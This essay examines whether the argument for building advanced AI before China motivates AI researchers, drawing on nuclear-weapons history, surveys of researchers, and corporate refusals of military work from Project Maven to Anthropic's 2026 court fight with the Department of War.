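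Secrecy helped weapons designers believe that their work was right. New employees did unclassified work while investigators checked their backgrounds, and getting a clearance made them members of a group. They couldn't tell their spouses what they did all day, so the people who understood their work best were colleagues who also thought it was right. Outside critics could seem uninformed. Nuclear tests were the final part of the training. A designer who correctly predicted the result of an explosion earned the respect of senior colleagues and became more confident that people could control these weapons.

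Gusterson argues that the scientists had learned their view of nuclear weapons, much as the protesters outside the gates had learned theirs. He doesn't think the scientists were in denial. This is more convincing than treating one side as normal and the other as ill, but it leaves open which side was right about deterrence.

In this case the defence argument did more to keep people than to recruit them. Because "deterrence" doesn't name a particular enemy, the argument could also continue after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, with less change than "stop Hitler" would have needed after Hitler's defeat. The scientists Gusterson studied were free to have doubts and were rarely silenced by threats, but the laboratory gave them few occasions to discuss those doubts.

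### The physicists who refused Star Wars money

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to protect the United States from nuclear missiles, soon named the Strategic Defense Initiative and nicknamed "Star Wars". It was easier to present as defence than any earlier weapon because its only purpose was to stop an attack. But many physicists thought it couldn't work, including Bethe, Garwin and Gottfried, who argued that an enemy could overwhelm the system for much less than it would cost to build. One of their reports greatly overestimated how many satellites it would need. They corrected the error publicly, and the corrected numbers led to the same conclusion.

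In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. By May 1986, according to the organisers, about 6,500 people had signed, roughly 3,700 of them professors or senior researchers and 2,800 graduate students. The signers included 57% of the faculty in the country's 20 leading physics departments. They said that a reliable defence of the population was not technically feasible, and that universities which took the money would lend credibility to a dubious programme.

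At those departments, a physicist who took the money would have gone against most of their colleagues. The government described the work as defence, but the signers still opposed it because they knew enough physics to judge that description for themselves. In 1950, by contrast, opponents of the hydrogen bomb could call it evil but had to admit that the Russians might build one.

Most professors who signed the pledge had tenure, and many had never needed military money, so they gave up much less than Rotblat did. The programme still received far more research proposals than it could fund, and weapons laboratories such as Livermore continued the work. The pledge probably hurt the programme's prestige more than its supply of scientists.

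In this case, supporters kept using the defence argument after the original threat had gone by applying it to a new enemy. After the Soviet collapse, the US government continued to work on missile defence, mainly to stop smaller attacks from countries such as North Korea. The defence argument did not silence the critics, who worked at universities and did not need a security clearance to speak freely.

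### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Manhattan Project took place during a world war, and some of its scientists had fled the enemy. The Korean War later persuaded people whom Teller's appeal had not. The United States and China are not at war, so these cases may exaggerate how well the argument works on AI researchers. The exodus of 1946 suggests that many people stop feeling a duty when the fighting ends. Livermore is a better comparison because its scientists worked in peacetime and mostly joined for the interesting problems.

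Governments also employed the bomb-makers or paid for their work. They could classify a physicist's doubts as well as his research, and could end his career by withdrawing his security clearance. An AI company can sue over trade secrets, but it can't invoke national security to stop a former employee from working for a competitor. AI researchers should therefore find it easier to object than Rotblat did. But a researcher whose shares could be worth millions has a financial reason to stay, and we can't learn much about its effect from these histories because nobody at Los Alamos had such shares. It was also clearer whom the bomb-makers' work helped, because the Manhattan Project, unlike an AI company, had no American rivals.

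The largest difference from AI is that the bomb-makers feared what governments would do with the bomb, but did not expect to lose control of it. A country can deter an enemy with a bomb it controls, so "better us than them" was at least a coherent reason to build one. Tegmark argued that this reason fails for an AI system that nobody can control.

The physicists briefly faced something closer to the AI problem. Early in 1942, Teller's first rough equations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might set off a runaway reaction in the light elements of the earth's crust. By that summer, better calculations indicated that it wouldn't. The physicists understood the relevant physics well enough to work out the answer before building anything, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation for superintelligence.

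## What AI researchers say about China, duty and their own work

The people who argue in public that democracies must build advanced AI first are mostly executives, investors, officials and former employees. Surveys and interviews give some idea of how far AI researchers agree with them. Few researchers bring up China when asked what worries them about AI or why they build it. But no large survey seems to have asked people at frontier companies about China directly.

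### What worries AI researchers

The largest recent survey, from University College London, is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), mistaken or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Only 0.2%, a handful of people, wrote about geopolitics. The one such answer printed in the paper expresses a fear of a new cold war rather than a fear of losing one.

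The count probably misses some people who worry about China. One respondent wrote that AI could be misused "in the wrong hands", a phrase someone else might use with the Chinese government in mind. The answers also date from the summer of 2024, six months before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese AI famous. And 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so a few hundred frontier researchers who thought about China every day would barely show up in these percentages. Still, if the race argument had persuaded AI researchers in general, more of them would probably have mentioned something like it.

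The same survey has better evidence about the belief that someone will build advanced AI anyway. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These are group averages, so the people who worry may not be the people who want speed. But the pattern fits the idea that believing AGI is inevitable allows people to see it as dangerous and still want it built quickly, with or without a Chinese rival.

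Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues did ask about China by name in an older survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In autumn 2019, they questioned 524 researchers who had published at one of the field's two leading conferences. Each researcher saw five of 13 issues and rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage them carefully. Most issues scored about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, but "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" came last, at 1.77. The American public had given it 2.52 the year before.

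That low score is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have taken the risk seriously but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. Researchers who wanted America to win might also have given a low score, because the question was about making the competition safer. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from China rated the issue at 2.26, those with American degrees at 1.90 and those with European degrees at 1.59. The difference between the Chinese and American groups could be due to chance.

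In their answers about trust, researchers rated Chinese technology companies below every American one on the list except Facebook, so many of them might accept that a Chinese company would use advanced AI worse than an American one. But those who worked in the United States gave the US military only 0.73 out of 3 for trust with advanced AI, about half the 1.56 the public gave it. They put the most trust in scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations. Someone with these views could easily want neither China nor the Pentagon to have superintelligence, but the entente strategy and Aschenbrenner's Project both require the Pentagon, or something like it, to have it.

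### Working for the military

Defence work is the closest thing to a test of patriotic motives, because most AI researchers can turn it down and stay in the field. The recent evidence is thin. O'Donovan and colleagues found that respondents clearly wanted more government money for AI in healthcare and education but were much less enthusiastic about military AI. The respondents worked in 92 countries, so they did not all have the same country's military in mind.

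The more detailed surveys were done before ChatGPT and the chip controls. In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown think tank. The title quotes two respondents, but most held milder views. 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. When asked for the most convincing reason to do such work, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for the country. When given a list of benefits instead, respondents most often chose interesting problems, and just under half chose civic duty.

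They also asked what would make people more willing to do the work. Among those who already felt positive about it, 40% (about 21 people) said a greater threat to the United States from foreign adversaries would, compared with only 9% (three people) of those who felt negative. If the same is true of the China argument, it does little to persuade people who dislike the work, though it may reassure those who have already agreed to do it.

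In one experiment, 86% of those who read about a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those who read about a project on augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers. Presenting a project as a joint effort with allies made no significant difference. But fewer than 30 people read each description, so a coalition of democracies could still have a modest appeal that the experiment missed.

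Engineers can also consider China a serious threat and still be uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers from defence contractors, Silicon Valley companies and leading computer science departments. According to Executive Gov (2022), more than 75% of each group considered China and Russia serious threats, and nearly 90% of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. At least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET, which compared the two surveys, reports that 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision.

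The researchers in Zhang and colleagues' international sample were more hostile to military work. Among them, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such work. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics.

| Survey | When | Who took part | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
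| Zhang and colleagues | September and October 2019 | Authors at two leading AI conferences | 524 of 3,030 people invited |
| Aiken and colleagues | March to May 2020 | Staff with AI skills at US companies | 160 of about 4,000 |
| RAND, as described by CSET | December 2020 to April 2021 | US software engineers | 1,178, a response rate of 1.1% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | Authors of AI papers worldwide | 4,260 of 99,516 |

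So few people replied that those who did may differ from those who didn't. Aiken and colleagues tried leaving defence and national security out of their invitation and got about the same response, which is mildly reassuring. A bigger problem is that building a frontier model isn't weapons work, so someone who would never program a drone might be happy to train a general model that keeps America ahead.

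### The reasons frontier researchers give

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers San Francisco's AI scene, has asked researchers at the frontier AI companies why they do their work. She spoke to each of them off the record for about an hour, and some were friends while others were strangers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, she said it was "not an uncommon belief" among them that AI would displace millions of jobs and had perhaps a 10% chance of killing everybody.

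The most common reason these researchers gave for carrying on was the hope that AI, if it goes well, will cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from bad jobs. Many also thought that someone would build it anyway, so they might as well be there to make it safer. Some wanted a financial stake because they feared that people without one would have no economic power later.

China isn't among these reasons, even in the full interview. When Sun explains the researchers' thinking, she mentions rival American companies, saying that OpenAI, xAI and Google would keep going if Anthropic dropped out. China comes up in other contexts, such as public opinion in China and Amodei's refusal to sell to Chinese companies.

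Sun was summarising private conversations, and she didn't say how many people she had spoken to or how many gave each reason. She might have left out a reason that only one researcher in ten gave. But she had already reported on fears of Chinese spies in Silicon Valley and had visited Chinese AI companies, so she was more likely than most interviewers to notice if people kept mentioning China.

Other accounts of these motives also leave China out. *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?*, a post that explains worried researchers to a lay audience, lists seven reasons for staying, including a commitment to science for its own sake, the belief that AGI is still far away, and the hope that AI will reduce other global dangers. Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that when the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI, he cited a risk of losing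 control of AI in the very near term as a reason to take the job.

Goedecke, a commentator who describes himself as on the fringes of this world, also explains how a researcher can feel a duty to build first without thinking about China. If the first lab to build a self-improving AI could then stop every other lab, a researcher who trusts their own lab should work day and night to make sure nobody worse gets there first. This is the China argument with another company as the rival. Altman reasoned this way about Google in 2015.

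For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research, the development that is supposed to make a small national lead impossible to close. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. One former frontier researcher feared that whoever did it first would permanently control the future of AI development, which is close to what Aschenbrenner believes. But rivalry with China isn't among the themes the paper reports, and the competition participants described was mostly between companies. The interviewers asked about risks and rules, not personal motives, and 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part.

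Some insiders do cite China, and Aschenbrenner is the clearest example. In *spy mania!*, a newsletter from early 2025, Sun quotes his line "If we're lucky, we'll be in an all-out race with the CCP". If we were unlucky, he expected a war. He says that OpenAI fired him for telling its board about his fears of foreign espionage. If that is right, raising the Chinese threat didn't help his standing at the company, at least in 2024. But he published his case after he had left, and he isn't a typical employee, since he wrote a 165-page essay about superintelligence. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, gave a patriotic reason for joining the Army Reserve, but he was explaining his military service, not his work on AI.

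People's stated reasons may not be their real ones. A researcher might rather talk about curing cancer than about company shares, even off the record. Sun heard from a friend, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to take jobs at AI labs. That is consistent with money mattering a lot, but the excitement of the work could also explain it.

China may also matter to people who don't mention it. A researcher who says "if we stop, OpenAI will do it" has a good answer to why one company shouldn't stop. If someone asks why the government couldn't stop all the American companies, the researcher needs a different rival, and China is the obvious one. An interviewer who didn't ask that follow-up could easily miss how much the belief that advanced AI is inevitable depends on China.

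### Which way stigma runs

A patriotic reason can protect researchers from their peers' disapproval only if their peers disapprove of their work. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), the published summary of Sun's interview, says that "doomer" (someone who expects AI to end in disaster) has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. On that account, the stigma falls on people who want to slow AI development.

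Sun was more careful in the interview itself, telling 80,000 Hours that she was mainly describing startups and venture capital. She said her description was "less true at the AI labs", where plenty of so-called doomers work. She thinks technical safety research has real status among AI researchers, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. She also said that most people who work on making models more capable care about alignment. So it seems quite normal for people at frontier companies to worry about AI while building it.

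Some startup founders have gone further and advertise the harm, which Sun calls "vice signaling". Mechanize announces that it will automate all human labour, and Cluely's slogan is "Cheat on everything". Founders who boast about such things to their peers don't need the argument about China to make themselves respectable.

Field and colleagues heard something similar about the labs. Researchers at frontier companies said their leaders encouraged discussion of AI that improves itself. A doctoral student said that raising the subject in universities could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Even defence work may carry less stigma than the protests against it suggest. Two years after thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract, Aiken and colleagues' respondents chose negative reactions from peers and low prestige less often than most other drawbacks.

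So there is little sign that people who build frontier AI face much disapproval from the colleagues they see every day. That seriously weakens the idea that the China argument spreads because it protects them from such disapproval. The argument could still help researchers whose friends work at independent safety organisations, or those who feel guilty without anyone blaming them. Sun said that she probably wouldn't build something she thought was this dangerous, and a researcher who is friends with her might want an answer to that.

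More of the disapproval comes from outside the industry. Sun mentions booing at graduation ceremonies, campaigns against artists who work with AI companies, and attacks on Altman's house. The China argument probably does little to reduce this disapproval, because the critics she calls "AI populists" mostly object to a few rich people taking control and to the harm AI does to ordinary workers, and an American victory over China would fix neither. Most voters also preferred safety rules to a lead over China in polls that made them choose. Researchers might find it easier to convince their parents than a union organiser, but nobody seems to have studied what researchers tell their families.

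The argument is more useful in Washington, where people can lose standing for seeming soft on China. In *spy mania!*, Sun describes a survey of foreign-policy professionals by Michael Cerny and Rory Truex. About a quarter reported professional pressure to sound more hawkish on China, and many feared looking naive or compromised. Yet over 90% thought the president should not declare a new cold war, so some may take a harder line in public than in private. Researchers who train models mostly don't face that pressure, though their companies' lobbyists do.

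### Foreign researchers in America, and researchers in China

Many people at American AI companies aren't American. Sun wrote in *spy mania!* that the labs have "entire teams without a US passport", though she gave no overall percentage. Many others are presumably immigrants who have become citizens. An appeal to engineers' duty to their country is awkward for someone whose country is India or France, and more so for someone whose parents live in Shanghai.

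Some immigrants may still find the argument convincing, as Shyam Sankar did, and a person who left China because of its government may fear that government more than most Americans do. But Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who had studied in China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than American-educated researchers did, and that the gap between their trust in the two was smaller. These researchers would probably be harder to convince that China would use AI much worse.

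The race framing can also drive these people away. Sun reports that suspicion of Chinese spies, and the visa problems it brings, had led many talented Chinese people to turn down AI jobs or forced them to return to China. A man at a bar called one of her sources, an Asian woman, a "honeypot". Researchers whom America pushes out may go to work for its competitors, so the race framing could shrink the American lead.

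Patriotism also motivates some technologists in China. After a trip there in August 2025, Sun wrote in *america against china against america* that policies such as export controls "only fuel their patriotic drive". She quotes someone telling her that "China feels bullied" and that America can't slow it down. An AI researcher in Shenzhen with a master's degree from California told her that he and his colleagues didn't think about risks at all. He also made clear that a job at a top American lab was still the most desirable.

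A writer who grew up in China got a different impression from a nine-day tour of almost every major Chinese lab in spring 2026. *Mandate of AI*, the writer's account of the tour, reports that AI people there "simply don't think about the race at all", and that hardly anyone in the labs considered themselves near-equals of Silicon Valley. They used Anthropic's Claude through workarounds and badly wanted Nvidia's chips. The writer thinks researchers don't dwell on the race because the Chinese state decides what AI is for, and they leave such questions to it. In 1950, Edward Teller wanted American physicists to take much the same attitude.

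These impressions can both be right, since a researcher can resent American sanctions without expecting to beat America. They aren't independent, though, because Sun came up with the idea for the 2026 tour and went along. *Mandate of AI* also warns that Chinese researchers choose their words carefully in front of Westerners who might write them down. When the group asked about AGI, researchers at different labs gave nearly the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace them, even though the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are working towards AGI.

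## When employees and companies refused military work, 2018 to 2026

Saying in a survey that you would refuse military work requires no sacrifice. Between 2018 and 2026, several groups of employees, and eventually a whole company, did refuse some military work, even though officials told them the country needed it.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon was collecting drone video faster than analysts could watch it, so in April 2017 it set up Project Maven to apply AI to the video. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence and later vice chair of the national security commission on AI, signed the order. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles. The company called this a non-offensive use, but employees who learned of the contract thought the same software could help the military choose whom to bomb.

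In April 2018 an open letter from Google employees to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, became public. They began by saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked Pichai to cancel the Maven contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". They answered the argument that someone else would do the work anyway by saying that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement didn't make Maven any less risky for Google. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

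In June, Google gave in and said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

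Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir. The employees changed who did the work but didn't stop the Pentagon from getting it, as the "someone else will build it" argument predicts. They also got one of the world's leading AI developers to stay out of weapons for more than six years.

The following year, critics accused Google of helping China. Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017 and had worked on a censored search engine for the Chinese market. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. President Trump repeated the charge on Twitter, and in July the investor Peter Thiel called Google's behaviour "seemingly treasonous". Thiel had co-founded Palantir, which competes for the kind of work Google had given up. Steven Mnuchin,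 the Treasury secretary, soon said that he and Trump had looked into the matter and knew of nothing that raised concerns.

The critics were right that it looks odd for a company to do AI research in Beijing while turning down the Pentagon, but this was a complaint about Google's managers. It makes little sense to accuse the staff of favouring China, because about 1,400 of them had also protested against the censored search engine. The accusation did Google little harm. After meeting Pichai, Trump announced that Pichai was "totally committed" to the US military, and the government imposed no penalty.

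Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, by contrast, refused in February 2019 when some employees asked him to cancel a $479 million contract for soldiers' augmented-reality headsets. He said Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Both companies could make the patriotic argument, and whether it prevailed depended largely on what their managers wanted to do.

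### How the AI companies took up defence work

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis had said that none of its technology would be used for military or intelligence purposes.

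By then Google's main American competitors had already taken up defence work, and all of them gave some version of the same reason.

| Company | What it did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, joined the weapons maker Anduril that December to work on defence against drones, and won a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 | American-led efforts should make sure AI upholds democratic values |
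| Meta | Opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and contractors in November 2024, and joined Anduril in making headsets for soldiers in May 2025 | American open models should succeed over Chinese ones |
| Anthropic | Began supplying defence and intelligence agencies in 2024, and won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 | Democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies |
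| Google | Dropped its pledge in February 2025, and won a contract worth up to $200 million that July | Democracies should lead in AI |

The reason doesn't quite explain the change, because Google could have helped democracies lead in AI without building weapons, as it had been doing since 2018. Hassabis and Manyika would also need to claim that a lead is worth much less if the armed forces can't use it. This is reasonable, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had made it more persuasive, but they didn't argue for it. The companies also had financial motives, because frontier models had become very expensive to build and the Pentagon was offering to pay for them.

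Staff objected less than they had over Maven, or at least less effectively. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but the contracts continued. After Google dropped the pledge, about 300 DeepMind employees in London reportedly moved to join a union, partly for that reason. Some OpenAI employees questioned the Anduril deal on internal message boards and asked how the company could limit the technology to defensive uses. Meta's deals drew no comparable public protest. By June 2025 executives from OpenAI and Meta were joining the Army Reserve.

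Employees may have come to accept the argument about democracies, but they also had less power than in 2018. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Nobody had presented that contract as a way to defend America against China, so the dismissals are a sign that managers had become less tolerant of protest in general.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

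Anthropic was an unlikely company to clash with the Pentagon. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company's terms for defence users allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

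In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He began by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that figure is right, this is one of the few cases where the China argument has cost an AI company a lot of money.

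As in his January essay, he opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle but thought democracies might need autonomous weapons. He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's AI too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person involved, and he had offered to work with the Department to make it more reliable.

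Anthropic's refusal, the best known of 2026, was much narrower than the one Google's employees had demanded over Project Maven eight years earlier. The employees had objected even to software that labelled drone video, while Amodei listed operational planning and cyber operations among the armed forces' existing uses of Claude.

### "A better and more patriotic service"

Officials were already talking about punishing Anthropic before it gave its final answer. Scientific American quotes one who told Axios that the administration would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand like this." On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days. According to an account the government didn't dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over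 the Department.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic still refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

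On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and said its selfishness was putting American lives at risk. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". He announced the supply chain label and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. The company would keep serving the Department for up to six months while the Department moved to "a better and more patriotic service".

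Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, as Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports. In an internal post that soon leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the post's tone and offered to keep supplying the armed forces at nominal cost until they had a replacement. He wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences".

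In their posts, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of disobeying the commander-in-chief and endangering soldiers, but neither mentioned China. Amodei was the one who brought up America's rivals. So accepting the race argument did not protect his company from being called unpatriotic. The two sides were fighting over who within a democracy decides how to use AI, and the argument that democracies must have the best AI doesn't settle that question.

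### The government's case

The best argument for the government is that elected leaders, not a supplier, should make military decisions. Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and voters can replace the president, but nobody elected Amodei. A supplier that can rule out lawful uses has some power over national defence, even if it uses that power well. If the law on surveillance is too weak, as Amodei says, the usual democratic remedy is to change it. Karp and Zamiska's view that engineers should equip soldiers and leave policy to elected leaders supports this argument, as does the view Edward Teller held in 1950.

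The Department also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Department could phone for permission when it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander might not have time to call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that identify the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Department before the ban that he did not object to the use.

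Michael feared that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic showed, and no one disputed, that it can't reach a model once the Department has installed it. But the Department will want newer versions, and Anthropic trains those. Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the military to inspect as it would a piece of hardware. People who worry that AI developers can't fully understand or control their own systems make a similar argument.

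These are good reasons for the Department to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons to stop a company that sells the army boots from using Claude in its accounts department. Anthropic never denied the Department's right to switch, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the change. The government also behaved as if it didn't fully believe in the danger. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here." By the summer several agencies were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

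### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was likely to do this. She also found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public. She noted that the two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and that nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote. She struck down the supply chain risk label, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

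In Washington, an appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. The law in that case is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He also took seriously the possibility that restricted AI models could shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

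Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had already called the decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She read "manipulate" to mean only deceptive acts, because the words around it include "sabotage", and thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would now have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

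Lin and Katsas disagreed about the government's motive, though the judges in Washington did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while Katsas concluded that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin's evidence is strong for the sweeping orders of 27 February, which the government announced on social media the day after Amodei's statement. Katsas's explanation is more plausible for the narrower decision to keep Claude out of military systems, because Hegseth had demanded the term from every supplier.

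On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court probably would. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic is still shut out of the Department's supply chain under the broader law, but other agencies and companies can deal with Anthropic. The Department hasn't waited for the courts. In September, its officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work to other companies' models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

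### Whether the framing made refusal costlier

Refusing cost Anthropic far more than it had cost Google. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the label, and at least one partner switched to a competitor's model for a government contract. Anthropic told Lin's court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stayed in force. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the forecast came from a party to the case and Lin suspended the measures within a month.

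Trump was president in both cases, so a change of president can't explain the difference. But by the second case, AI had become much more useful to the armed forces, and Claude was already running inside classified systems, while Google's software had been part of a pilot project. Anthropic had also argued with the government in public, which Lin considered the main reason for the punishment. So nobody can say how much presenting the work as national defence added to the consequences of refusing it.

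The effect of the defence framing is fairly clear in one court decision. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against interfering with the Department's choice of AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic would have had a better chance in peacetime. The Korean War had similarly weakened the opponents of the hydrogen bomb.

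But officials failed to turn other researchers against Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief in Lin's court, warning that the punishment would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood how AI could go wrong. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in the appeals court, in their personal capacities, although OpenAI had just taken a Pentagon contract and both companies compete with Anthropic. The signers were a tiny, self-selected group, since colleagues who agreed with Hegseth had less reason to write to a judge. Still, if calling a refusal unpatriotic reliably turned peers against it, people at rival companies would have been unlikely to defend Anthropic's under their own names.

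Some people who take the rivalry with China seriously also supported Anthropic. ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress joined a brief on its side, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that in the autumn Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's edge in AI. People can therefore use the race argument to defend a refusal as well as to condemn one. If democracies deserve to win because they don't spy on their own citizens, a company that refuses to help with such spying can say it is protecting what makes them deserve to win.

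### Refusing weapons and refusing to build frontier AI

These employees and companies refused particular uses of AI, but none of them refused to build frontier AI. Most of the Google employees who signed the Maven letter went back to work at a company that was trying to build AGI. Anthropic kept training stronger models throughout its dispute, and its Mythos model is one reason the government kept talking to it.

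The difference matters because, on the strong form of the race argument, the country needs the general model more than any single weapon. Someone who refuses only weapons work can still help train that model. Refusing to build frontier AI should therefore, in principle, look much less patriotic than refusing to build weapons.

Turning down a job at a frontier company attracts much less attention than refusing military work. Refusing military work gives people something specific to argue about, such as a contract, a customer or a deadline. A researcher who turns down a job works somewhere else, and officials don't post about it. The government also has no obvious way to punish that researcher, since it can cancel contracts but can't easily force anyone to train a model.

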